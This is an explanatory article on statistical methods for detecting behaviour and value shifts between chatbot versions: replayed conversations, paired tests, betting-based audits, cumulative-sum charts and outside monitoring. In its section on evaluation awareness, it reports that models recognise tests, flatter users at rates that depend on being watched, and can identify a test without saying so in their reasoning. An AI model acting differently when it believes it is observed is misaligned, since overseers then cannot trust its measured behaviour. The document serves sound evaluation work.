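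Replaying the older version on the same conversations as the newer one makes the comparison more reliable, because a problem such as a faulty search tool then affects both and part of the error cancels out. Comparing the two versions' real traffic is riskier because users and topics change. In OpenAI's data, the rate for a typical category varied more from week to week while one version was in service than it did between that version and the next.

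### From graded answers to a forecast

Suppose a developer replays 100,000 conversations with a candidate, and the grader flags 12 answers for praising a plainly bad plan. For K flagged answers out of N, Williams and colleagues estimate the rate as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{K + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N + 1} = \frac{12.5}{100{,}001} \approx 12.5 \text{ per } 100{,}000$$

The added half keeps the forecast above zero when the grader flags nothing. The same approach models the true rate as a beta distribution with parameters K + ½ and N − K + ½. The middle 95% of that distribution runs from 6.6 to 20.3 per 100,000.

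That range accounts only for sampling error. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5. Based on that record, the real rate would have about an even chance of falling between 8.3 and 18.8. Some errors are far larger. For calculator hacking, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. That forecast corresponds to about three flagged answers in 200,000, for which the formula gives an upper limit of 4.0.

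The grader's mistakes matter more when a behavior is rare. If it wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 20,000, about five of the 12 flags are false. People should therefore read all 12 flagged answers and a sample of the unflagged ones. The developer has to keep the grader unchanged between the forecast and the later check.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may alter its behavior. It can make versions seem to differ when they don't. Suppose both versions flatter users in 20% of answers when they don't recognize a test and in 5% when they do. If the older version recognizes 20% of the test prompts and the newer one 60%, their measured rates are 17% and 11%. The newer version seems to flatter users less, although users would notice no difference.

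Models are less likely to recognize replayed conversations as tests because real people wrote them for their own purposes. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Monitors searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment, and for reasoning about how somebody might be overseeing or scoring it.

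| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Tests for scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

Ordinary ability tests were almost as easy to recognize, at 99% or more, often from clues such as exam-style questions. The 26.8% comes mainly from one set of prompts about sabotaging safety tests. On 13 of the other 14 sets, the figure was 4% or less, even though the separate copy recognized nearly every transcript. A model can evidently have enough information to identify a test without mentioning that it is a test, so testers shouldn't rely on its written reasoning alone.

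GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations here, which is the easiest case. A candidate has to continue conversations whose earlier answers came from another version, and it might detect the difference in style. Testers can check whether it does by running the same measurements on the candidate's replays.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside testers don't have access to a company's private conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a set of chatbot conversations whose users agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues regenerated the last answer in 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5 versions, then compared how often each category of behavior appeared with its rate in real use. The WildChat estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted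 which of two versions would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to detect a small shift. Errors were about 37 times as large for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

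Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error factor for forecasts of misaligned behavior only from 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

Public conversations allow comparisons across companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staged safety tests, the WildChat and Petri rankings correlated at 0.97. They suggest that both rankings may partly reflect general quality, and that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI models.

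WildChat is also less reliable for detecting value shifts because developers can train on it, as Bhatia and colleagues did in their experiments. A version trained on these conversations may respond to them differently than to new ones, so outsiders should add some recent conversations from consenting users.

### Grading values instead of misbehavior

OpenAI's 20 categories track things a model shouldn't do. If a new version began to side with employers in workplace disputes, politely and accurately, its behavior would not fall under any of them. OpenAI notes that the replay method could measure any property of a model in use, so detecting this kind of shift would mainly require changing the graders.

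The closest example is Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, from July 2026. The company sampled 309,815 real conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, split equally among Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Claude labeled each of 339 values as present or absent in Claude's side of each conversation. Anthropic then reduced the labels to four scales, one of which runs from deference to caution, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed.

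From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the average moved 0.33 standard deviations towards caution and 0.31 towards depth rather than brevity. If scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Opus 4.6 one about 59% of the time. Few users would notice the difference in a single conversation, but it could affect a great deal of advice.

The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out that the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation left after the adjustments, and that Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, assigned the labels. The adjustments may also miss differences between the people who choose each model. Replaying the same conversations with both versions would remove that last problem.

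Some evidence suggests that graders can detect differences between versions from conversations. In Sheahan (2026), *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, models that read only real conversations identified the complaint that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o. The models were not told what to look for, so the approach suits differences nobody thought to test. However, the complaint was already well known, so this was a check against a known answer.

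Labeling which values appear in an answer doesn't show which side a version takes. Two answers about a dismissal may both express "fairness", one towards the employee and one towards the employer. To measure a value shift, a grader has to decide whether the user's message calls for a value judgment, identify the values or sides in conflict, and then score which one the answer favors. Descriptions of each score, like those on Zhang and colleagues' 0–6 scale, would work for the last step if the grader writes them before seeing either version's answer. The grader should record refusals separately. Outsiders can use the list of values from *Values in the Wild*, which published the full set and how often each value appeared.

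Values are also much easier to measure precisely than rare misbehavior. If 2,000 of 100,000 replayed conversations involve a workplace dispute, and the candidate sides with the employer in 600 of them, the rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The developer should report this rate as a share of disputes, because as a share of all conversations, a rise from 30% to 36% would appear as a change from 0.6% to 0.72%.

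## Testing whether a difference is real and whether small ones add up

Two versions almost never get exactly the same score, even if their values are identical, because chatbots choose their words partly by chance. Testers therefore need a rule for telling a value shift from noise, and a way to notice shifts that are too small for any single comparison to detect but can add up over a series of releases.

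### Comparing the versions prompt by prompt

Suppose both versions advise on the same 1,000 workplace disputes, once each. The older version sides with the employer in 300 of them and the newer one in 330, a shift of three percentage points. If testers treat the results as two unrelated samples, the difference has a standard error of 2.1 points. The shift is then 1.4 standard errors, below the 1.96 needed for a 5% false alarm rate.

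But the versions answered the same prompts, so testers can compare them dispute by dispute:

| | Newer version sides with employer | Newer version does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Older version sides with employer** | 250 | 50 |
| **Older version does not** | 80 | 620 |

Let d be +1 for a dispute where only the newer version sides with the employer, −1 where only the older one does, and 0 where they agree. The average of d is still 0.03, but its standard error is much smaller:

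$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.130 - 0.03^2}{1000}} \approx 0.0114$$

The shift is now 2.6 standard errors, which chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that pairing two models' scores by question helps whenever the models tend to score high and low on the same questions. Successive versions of one model usually do. Random variation between repeated answers hides some of that agreement, so averaging several answers per prompt makes the comparison more precise. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question from each model instead of one cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that averaging reduces the paired standard error on a 164-problem coding test from about 4 points to between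 1 and 2.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. If one version supports a proposal in 30% of its one-word answers and the next does so in 45%, both would answer "no" every time at temperature 0, hiding the shift. At that setting, a change from 49% to 51% would look like a complete reversal.

The standard error formula leaves out some sources of noise. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), 40 model configurations each answered the same questions twice. The test wrongly found a difference in 2 of the 40, as expected at a 5% false alarm rate. However, scores for one unchanged model varied by up to about three points between server instances. Testers who control the servers should run both versions on the same instance.

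### When the test finds nothing

A test that finds no shift may have been too small to detect one, so testers should report how large a shift it could have missed. If the paired difference is 0.5 points with a standard error of 1.14, its 90% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 2.4, so any shift is probably smaller than 2.4 points in either direction.

Such a limit holds only for the settings used. Kaplan fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether it would turn down resources and powers that its task didn't require. When the model reasoned before answering, it turned them down as often as a copy trained only on correct advice, to within three points. With reasoning switched off, it did so 30 points less often. Users can often shorten reasoning or turn it off, so testers should compare versions with and without it where the developer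 allows this.

### Several wordings of one question

A fixed test should ask each question in several wordings, but those wordings aren't independent evidence. If a newer version has become harsher about one dispute, it will probably be harsher in all five wordings of it. With m wordings per question and a correlation of ρ between their differences, the variance of the average is larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of

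$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Suppose the 1,000 disputes were 200 disputes in five wordings each, with a correlation of 0.4 between wordings of the same dispute. The variance is then multiplied by 2.6, the standard error rises from 1.1 to 1.8 points, and the three-point shift is no longer distinguishable from chance. In Kaplan's data, which had six wordings per question, the variance factor was as high as three. Miller found that on a reading test where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one, a variance factor of about nine.

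The simplest remedy is to average the differences over all wordings of a question, so that each question contributes one number, and to use the number of questions as n. Testers who estimate the error by resampling should draw whole questions with all their wordings, as Kaplan did and the software described in *evalci* (2026) does.

### Testing 50 values at once

An average over many values can hide a shift in one of them. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behavior did not move, although two of the seven did. Testers therefore have to test each value separately, which produces more false alarms. With 50 values and a 5% false alarm rate for each, two versions with identical values would set off 2.5 false alarms on average. If the 50 tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

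$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

The two standard corrections both start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest, where a p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if nothing had changed. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49 and so on, and reports shifts until a p-value exceeds its threshold. It keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the i-th smallest with 0.05 × i/50, finds the largest p-value that is within its threshold, and reports the shifts with that p-value or a smaller one. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported shifts to 5%, provided the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

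Suppose testers run 50 tests. The five smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0009, 0.0021, 0.0035 and 0.012, and the other 45 are above 0.05. Without correction, testers would report five shifts. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps four and Holm keeps two. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first search, where someone will follow up each reported shift. Holm suits a public claim that a version has changed.

Both corrections make small shifts harder to detect. At the strictest threshold, 0.05/50, a test needs about 2.2 times as many prompts for the same power. The correction also has to cover every value testers looked at, including any they don't report.

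Another safeguard is to retest the flagged values on new questions. Values that stand out among many often do so partly by luck, so their shifts usually look smaller the second time. Kaplan wrote new questions for the two behaviors that had moved most in the preliminary run, and the measured drop in one of them went from about 18 points to 12.

### A test that testers can stop at any time

All these tests assume that testers fix the number of prompts in advance. If they check the result ten times as the answers come in and stop at the first difference that is significant at the 5% level, the false alarm rate rises to about 19%. But waiting for all the answers wastes money when the shift is large enough to show up early.

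Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, solve this problem by treating the test as a series of bets. The bettor is a small neural network that starts with one unit of money and tries to profit from any difference between the two versions:

1. Both versions answer the next prompt.
2. A grader gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. Call the older version's score b and the newer version's b′.
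3. The network, trained only on scores from earlier prompts, converts each score into a number φ between −½ and ½. It tries to give higher numbers to scores that are typical of the older version.
4. The test multiplies the winnings W by a betting score S.
5. If the winnings have reached 1/α, where α is the chosen false alarm rate, the test reports a change. Otherwise the network trains on the new scores too, and the test moves on to the next prompt.

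The formula for the bet on prompt t is

$$S_t = \frac{1 + \phi_{t-1}(b_t) - \phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} \times S_t, \qquad W_0 = 1$$

Here ε is the tolerance, the largest change that the test is set to ignore. When ε is zero, the test checks for any change.

If the versions' scores have the same distribution, φ(b) and φ(b′) are equal on average, so the expected value of S is 1 and the bet is fair. A series of fair bets has no expected profit. If a bettor who started with one unit and stopped on reaching 20 got there more than 5% of the time, the average payout would be more than the one unit staked. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, however long the betting goes on, so testers can check the winnings after every prompt and stop at any time.

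Take a version that supports a proposal in 40% of its answers and a successor that supports it in 55%. The grader scores support as 1 and anything else as 0, and the network has learned to convert a 1 to −0.1 and a 0 to +0.1. When only the newer version supports the proposal, which happens 33% of the time, the winnings rise by 20%. When only the older one does, 18% of the time, they fall by 20%. Otherwise they stay the same. Over many prompts they grow by about 2% per prompt, since 1.2^0.33 × 0.8^0.18 ≈ 1.02. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20, and the number of prompts needed is

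$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{\ln 1.02} \approx 151.3$$

so the winnings pass 20 at prompt 152. A tolerance of 0.01 divides every bet by e^0.01, which cuts the growth roughly in half and raises the number of prompts to 306. In practice the winnings jump around, and the network has to learn how to bet first. Smaller shifts take much longer. For the three-point shift in the workplace disputes, even the best possible bet grows by only 0.35% per prompt and needs about 860 prompts.

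### What the tolerance does

Richter and colleagues measure the difference between two versions as the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any allowed network could achieve. If that difference is no larger than ε, the expected value of S is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. The limit on false alarms therefore also holds for changes within the tolerance.

The test loses more power than this definition suggests. In the example, the average gap is 0.03, but the winnings grow by only 2% per prompt, because a 20% loss outweighs a 20% gain when the two multiply. With a tolerance of 0.025, the winnings would shrink even though the gap is larger than the tolerance. Even the best possible bet would increase the winnings by only 2.3% per prompt, so a tolerance above about 0.022 would usually hide this 15-point shift, however many prompts the testers used. The researchers prove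 that the test eventually detects any difference above the tolerance, provided that the network learns to bet well enough, but no network could meet that condition with a tolerance that high.

The tolerance, ε, is also awkward to choose because it isn't in percentage points. Richter and colleagues based it on changes they considered harmless, such as a different temperature and length limit. Their estimates of the distance between Llama 3 and two altered copies of it kept rising as they used more data, so a tolerance based on a few hundred answers is not a fixed standard. Testers should try a tolerance on simulated scores with a shift of known size before relying on it.

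### How well the test worked

Richter and colleagues tried the test on Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They removed the models' safety training by fine-tuning them on 50,000 unsafe answers and saved ten copies of each model during the process. The models then continued prompts chosen to draw out toxic language, and an automatic tool scored each continuation for toxicity.

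With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected a change in almost 80% of runs even for the altered copies of Llama 3 closest to the original. More distant copies needed fewer prompts, and the results for Gemma and Mistral were similar. The researchers also compared each original model with itself, and the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. They ran this comparison only 24 times per model, so the mathematical guarantee is better evidence than the measured rate.

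The experiment with tolerance is closer to a test for an unintended shift. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as translation and describing code, and its average toxicity rose each time. At a strict tolerance of 0.0038, the test detected all five changes in every run. It detected changes less often as the tolerance approached the estimated distance between the models.

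Toxicity is an easy case, because an automatic tool can score it from a single answer. The test can track any value that a grader can score from 0 to 1, but the grader's mistakes affect the results. It is also poor at finding changes that appear only on rare prompts. Without a tolerance, the test can be extended to several values at once, but Richter and colleagues leave open how to set a tolerance for more than one value.

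### Small shifts that add up

Suppose a model sides with employers in 30% of disputes, and this share rises by one percentage point with each new version. If testers use 1,000 independent prompts per version, comparing a version with its predecessor has about an 8% chance of detecting the change, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. Pairing, with the same standard error as before, would raise this only to about 14%. Over eight updates, the chance that at least one unpaired comparison raises an alarm is roughly even. But it would be about one in three even with no drift, so testers could easily dismiss a single alarm.

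The eighth successor differs from the original by eight points, and a test that uses the original as the baseline has about 97% power with the same number of prompts.

A tolerance makes the problem worse if testers apply it only between consecutive versions. If they accept any change of up to two points, a model that shifts 1.9 points in the same direction with each update passes every check, yet ends up 19 points from the original after ten updates. Even a perfectly precise test would miss this drift, because each change is within the tolerance.

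Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. The review *A victim of its own progress* describes how small losses can build up unnoticed when drug B is shown to be about as good as drug A, and drug C about as good as drug B. It proposes tying the permitted loss partly to the original trials against a placebo.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem in diagnostic software. They measured how often the software correctly identified sick patients and how often it correctly identified healthy ones, and allowed a loss of up to five points on either measure if the other improved. A simulated manufacturer kept proposing updates that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. When the regulator compared each update only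 with the last approved version, both measures fell from about 79% to 72%. When it compared each update with the original, or with every version it had approved, both measures stayed near 78%.

The tolerance for a value should limit movement in both directions because, unlike accuracy, a value such as siding with employers may not have a better and a worse direction.

### Cumulative-sum charts

Comparing only the newest version with the original wastes the results from the versions in between. Factories have long used a method that includes them, the cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small deviations from a target until their total is too large to be chance. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the standard form. Let y be the latest result minus the baseline, divided by the standard deviation of a single result. The chart keeps one running sum for upward shifts and one for downward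 shifts:

$$C_i^{+} = \max(0,\; C_{i-1}^{+} + y_i - k), \qquad C_i^{-} = \max(0,\; C_{i-1}^{-} - y_i - k)$$

The allowance k, measured in standard deviations, is usually half the shift that testers want to detect. Subtracting k each time keeps the sums near zero when nothing has changed. The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a limit h.

This invented run has a baseline of 30% and 1,000 prompts per version, which gives a standard deviation of 1.45 points. The chart uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

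| Version | Sides with employer | y | Upward sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | −0.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 30.7% | 0.48 | 0 |
| 3 | 31.9% | 1.31 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 32.4% | 1.66 | 1.97 |
| 5 | 31.6% | 1.10 | 2.57 |
| 6 | 32.7% | 1.86 | 3.93 |
| 7 | 32.8% | 1.93 | 5.36 |

Every version is less than 1.96 standard deviations from the baseline, so comparing each one with the baseline separately would never have raised an alarm, but the chart raises one at version 7. The sum last left zero at version 3, which suggests the shift began there. The average since then gives an estimate of 32.3% for the current level.

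The same source compares this chart with an ordinary one that raises an alarm when a single result is more than three standard deviations from the baseline. The table shows the average number of versions until each raises an alarm, with shifts converted to points for this example.

| Lasting shift | Ordinary chart | Cumulative-sum chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations (0.7 points) | 155 | 38 |
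| 1 standard deviation (1.45 points) | 44 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations (2.9 points) | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 standard deviations (4.35 points) | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative-sum chart detects small shifts much faster than comparing each version with its predecessor, but it detects large ones slightly more slowly, so testers should use both. Ten versions is still a long wait if a company releases one every three months. Using 4,000 prompts per version instead of 1,000 halves the standard deviation, so the chart would detect the same 1.45-point shift after about four versions.

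With a limit of 5, each chart gives one false alarm in about 465 versions, so 50 charts tracking 50 values would give one about every nine versions. Lowering the limit to 3 would reveal a shift of one standard deviation after about six versions instead of ten. By a standard approximation, it would also cause a false alarm about every 59 versions on each chart, or nearly one per version across all 50.

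The baseline has to be much more precise than the results testers compare with it. If they measure the original version with only 1,000 prompts, the baseline could easily be wrong by one standard deviation. That error would look like a real shift on the chart and trigger an alarm after about ten versions. Collecting many more answers from the original while it is still available helps reduce the error.

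Machine learning researchers call the chart the Page-Hinkley test, and *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out that these researchers set the baseline differently. Common software uses the running average of all results so far, which moves with a slow drift and partly hides it. Testers looking for value shifts should enter a fixed baseline instead.

Settings that work for one model may fail for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used cumulative sums to detect worsening answers within long conversations. With settings chosen on GPT-4o mini, the method detected only 6 of 18 declines in a Llama model and 1 of 18 in a Gemma model. Drift within a conversation differs from drift between versions, but the result is a reason to re-estimate the standard deviation whenever a new version's answers vary more or less than before.

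### When the original is the wrong baseline

If a developer deliberately makes a model less deferential to employers, every later version will differ from the original on that value. Repeated alarms about this known change would be useless and could hide a further, unintended shift. The developer should start a new baseline at the first version with the intended change, for that value only, and record the reason. Otherwise, a developer could explain away any shift by resetting the baseline after finding it. Starting the new chart's sums at h/2 instead of zero makes it more sensitive at first, so it detects a shift of one standard deviation after an average of 6 versions instead of 10. False alarms become only slightly more frequent.

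The original is also a poor baseline if it was much worse than its successors. In another of Feng, Emerson and Simon's simulations, the software improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved. Comparing updates with the weak original allowed many of the declines, and accuracy ended at about 75%. Comparing them with the last approved version, or with all approved versions, gave about 80%. When change in one direction is clearly better, as with flattering users less, testers should compare each new version with the best earlier one as well as the original.

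The right answer to a test question can change because of events outside the model. A question about whether to report a colleague may call for different advice after a new law protects whistleblowers. Testers should remove such questions from the long-term comparison or start a new baseline for them.

The right baseline for finding out which training data caused a shift is a copy trained in the same way on data without the suspected cause, not the original model or the predecessor. Kaplan found that fine-tuning a Llama model on entirely correct medical advice lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points. Someone who compared the model trained on harmful advice with the unmodified one would have blamed the harmful content for that drop too.

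## Tracking a public chatbot from outside

Journalists, regulators and most researchers can't run two versions of a chatbot side by side whenever they like. Some can use a programming interface (API) to request a dated version until the company retires it. Others have only the chat window, where the company chooses the version and can replace it without notice. Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that neither group can ask last month's chatbot a new question. Outside testers therefore have to start collecting answers before they know what will change.

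### Asking on a schedule

Testers fix the questions in advance and use a new temporary chat each time so that memories of earlier conversations don't affect the answers. How often they ask determines which changes they can see. AI Watchman, a project that Metaxa and Engler describe, asks about hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature debated a bill on abortion medication, the project measured a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion. The rise was gone a week later. A monthly test would have had about a one-in-four chance of falling in that week, and a quarterly test about one in 13.

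When testers question a chatbot once a week, a rise that lasts one week shows up in only one measurement and could be chance. Testers who see a jump should repeat the questions the same day, because the change may not last. A practical schedule is to ask a small set of questions every day, and the full set whenever the company announces a release or the daily answers change. The old version often stays in the menu for a while after a release, so testers can question both versions on the same day.

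In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) tested five chatbot configurations from Mistral, Google and Anthropic twice a day for 30 days from September 13, 2026. Each configuration scored the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5 and of 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5, with a confidence level and a short comment for each. When Vasilyev sent the same prompt twice in a row, the two scores for an action differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, depending on the chatbot. From one day to the next, the difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger, probably because Vasilyev listed the actions in a new order each day. Testers who put many questions in one prompt should therefore reuse the same orders throughout.

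Testers should record the date and time of each answer, the exact model name and mode, the type of account, and whether web search was on. To follow what API customers get by default, they should request the general model name (such as "gpt-3.5-turbo") instead of a dated version. They should also log the company's announcements, because a change in the answers with no matching announcement may be a silent update. The programmer Willison (2023) suggested that the lack of release notes for ChatGPT might be "the biggest story" in the dispute over whether it was getting worse.

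Release notes help less when a company moves its users over in stages. According to Mistral's notes, its move to a new interface began on September 14, but Vasilyev's account didn't switch until September 27. Someone who relied on the announced date would have dated the account's switch 13 days too early.

### Detecting a silent update from the text

Testers can often tell that a service has changed without grading any answers, because a new model tends to write differently. They measure a simple feature of each text, such as its word count, and compare two samples with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every possible length, the test compares the share of each sample that is no longer than that, and takes the largest gap:

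$$D = \max_x \,\lvert F_1(x) - F_2(x) \rvert$$

Here F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of the two samples with at most x words. With n texts in each sample and a 5% false alarm rate, the test reports a change when D is larger than about

$$1.36\sqrt{2/n}$$

Suppose 55% of last month's answers had at most 150 words, compared with 46% of this month's, and the gap is smaller at every other length. D is then 0.09. With 1,000 answers per month, the threshold is 0.061, so the test reports a change. With 200 answers per month, the threshold is 0.136, so the test would not report a change.

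Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, tried this on 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets from each of five OpenAI models. Word count was as good at telling the models apart as far more elaborate measures, such as scores for emotional tone. The researchers also mixed texts from two models, which resembles a gradual rollout. With 11,000 texts per sample, word count was usually enough to detect a difference of three percentage points in the newer model's share of the texts, and with 22,000 it was usually enough to detect two points.

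Those limits are optimistic for current chatbots. By the paper's token counts, the newer model's texts were about 2.7 times as long as the older one's, which made them easy to tell apart. The samples also overlapped, so they differed less by chance than fresh answers from an unchanged model would. All five models are now obsolete.

A positive result also doesn't show what kind of change took place. Dima and colleagues added a line to a Llama model's instructions telling it to ignore the statement that it was the "brightest and happiest" model ever. The test detected the change across 3,000 book reviews, but the reviews had become gloomier on average. They also became gloomier when the line said "darkest and saddest".

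### Three changes behind unchanged names

Vasilyev's month of data contains three changes that make a good check on this method.

| | Sonnet 5, six days | Mistral, from September 27 | Opus 5, five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of comments | 71 to 83 characters | 31 to 90 characters (on actions) | No change |
| Average distance of action scores from zero | Little change | 3.20 to 2.50 | 2.80 to 2.04 (high effort setting) |
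| Other sign of a change | Sonnet reported a different knowledge cutoff | Mistral renamed an option in the interface | None |

A test of comment length could have detected the changes in Sonnet and Mistral, but it would have missed the change in Opus, even though that change greatly altered the model's judgments. At the high effort setting, the share of actions that Opus scored as zero rose from 0.3% to 8%. The frequency of words such as "uncertain" and "contested" would have been a better feature, because they became about twice as common in Opus's comments. Testers who care about values should therefore grade some answers on every run, even when the text features haven't changed.

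Vasilyev asked the Claude models for their knowledge cutoff every day. Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days it answered August 2026, and on another day it gave both answers at different times. A model's statements about itself are unreliable, but here they matched a change in its other answers. On September 22, in the middle of the unusual period, Sonnet answered January 2026 again, and its comments returned to their usual length. The day with both answers is a reason to spread requests across the day, because a company may be serving more than one configuration.

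Vasilyev identified Sonnet's unusual days from its self-reported cutoff, independently of the scores. Vasilyev could therefore compare the difference in comment length with the difference for every other choice of 6 days out of 29. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 choices gave a difference as large, though that figure is too small if neighboring days tend to be alike. For Opus, Vasilyev found the unusual days by looking at the scores, so testing those days would have exaggerated the evidence. The published test instead splits the month at September 22, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and the episode ended. Eleven of the 12 measures still differed at the 5% level.

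### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In the best-known outside comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou used OpenAI's API to put the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
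| Answered opinion poll questions | 97.6% | 22.1% | Almost all | Almost all |
| Correctly classified numbers as prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |

The researchers wrote 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, and labeled the responses by hand. With so few questions, GPT-3.5's rise from two direct answers to eight could be chance, but GPT-4's fall is too large to be chance.

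The 1,506 opinion questions came from American polls. The drop in GPT-4's response rate to 22.1% shows that the June snapshot refused far more often, but it doesn't show that the model's opinions changed. The result for GPT-3.5 is closer to a value shift. It answered nearly every question in both snapshots, and 27% of its opinions differed between them, while two runs of the same snapshot differed on only 2.8% (March) or 7.0% (June). That comparison rules out chance as the main explanation, but it doesn't show the direction of the changes. The study covers only two dates, so it can't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

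The prime-number result attracted the most attention. The first version of the paper tested only primes, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. In AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that the March snapshot almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "composite". On a test with only primes, that change in the default guess looks like a large loss of ability.

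Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the 500 primes, which gave the figures in the table. The June snapshot labeled 98.7% of the numbers composite. It no longer followed the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, the March snapshot scored 59.6% and the June one 51.0%, so most of the 33-point drop came from skipping the reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the drop didn't show a loss of ability, but they went too far in calling all the snapshots equally bad, since the March one scored 84% on the balanced test when it reasoned.

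A new default answer can likewise look like a change in values unless the questionnaire includes reversed statements, which serve the same purpose as the composite numbers.

### ChatGPT day by day

Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) sampled much more often in *ChatLog*. From March 5, 2023, they sent ChatGPT's underlying model the same 1,000 general questions three times a day and ran a larger set of 20 language and reasoning tasks every month. From one month to the next, 110 of the 120 task scores changed by less than 10%.

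The daily record shows how those changes happened. One of its measures is the share of words in an answer that also appear in a reference answer.

| Period in 2023 | Average score |
|---|---|
| March 5 to March 23 | 0.2816 |
| March 24 to May 9 | 0.2965 |
| May 10 to June 27 | 0.2960 |
| June 28 to August 14 | 0.2457 |
| August 15 to October 2 | 0.2457 |

The score jumped on March 24 and June 28 and barely moved in between. Tu and colleagues used the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo", which OpenAI redirects to newer versions, so the jumps probably mark the days OpenAI switched versions. Monthly sampling would have shown that something changed but not the day, which testers need to match a change to an announcement.

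Averaging can also make a jump look like gradual drift. Vasilyev plotted the average difference between answers against the number of days separating them. For Mistral, the difference rose steadily as the gap grew to weeks, even though nearly all of the change had happened on one day. This was because answers further apart were more likely to fall on opposite sides of that day. Testers should plot the score for each day before describing a change as slow.

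The mostly small shifts in ChatLog don't contradict the large ones Chen and colleagues found. ChatLog measured ability and wording, not values, and an average can stay steady while many individual answers change. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 4 points between March and June, but 12% of its answers changed.

### Is ChatGPT moving right?

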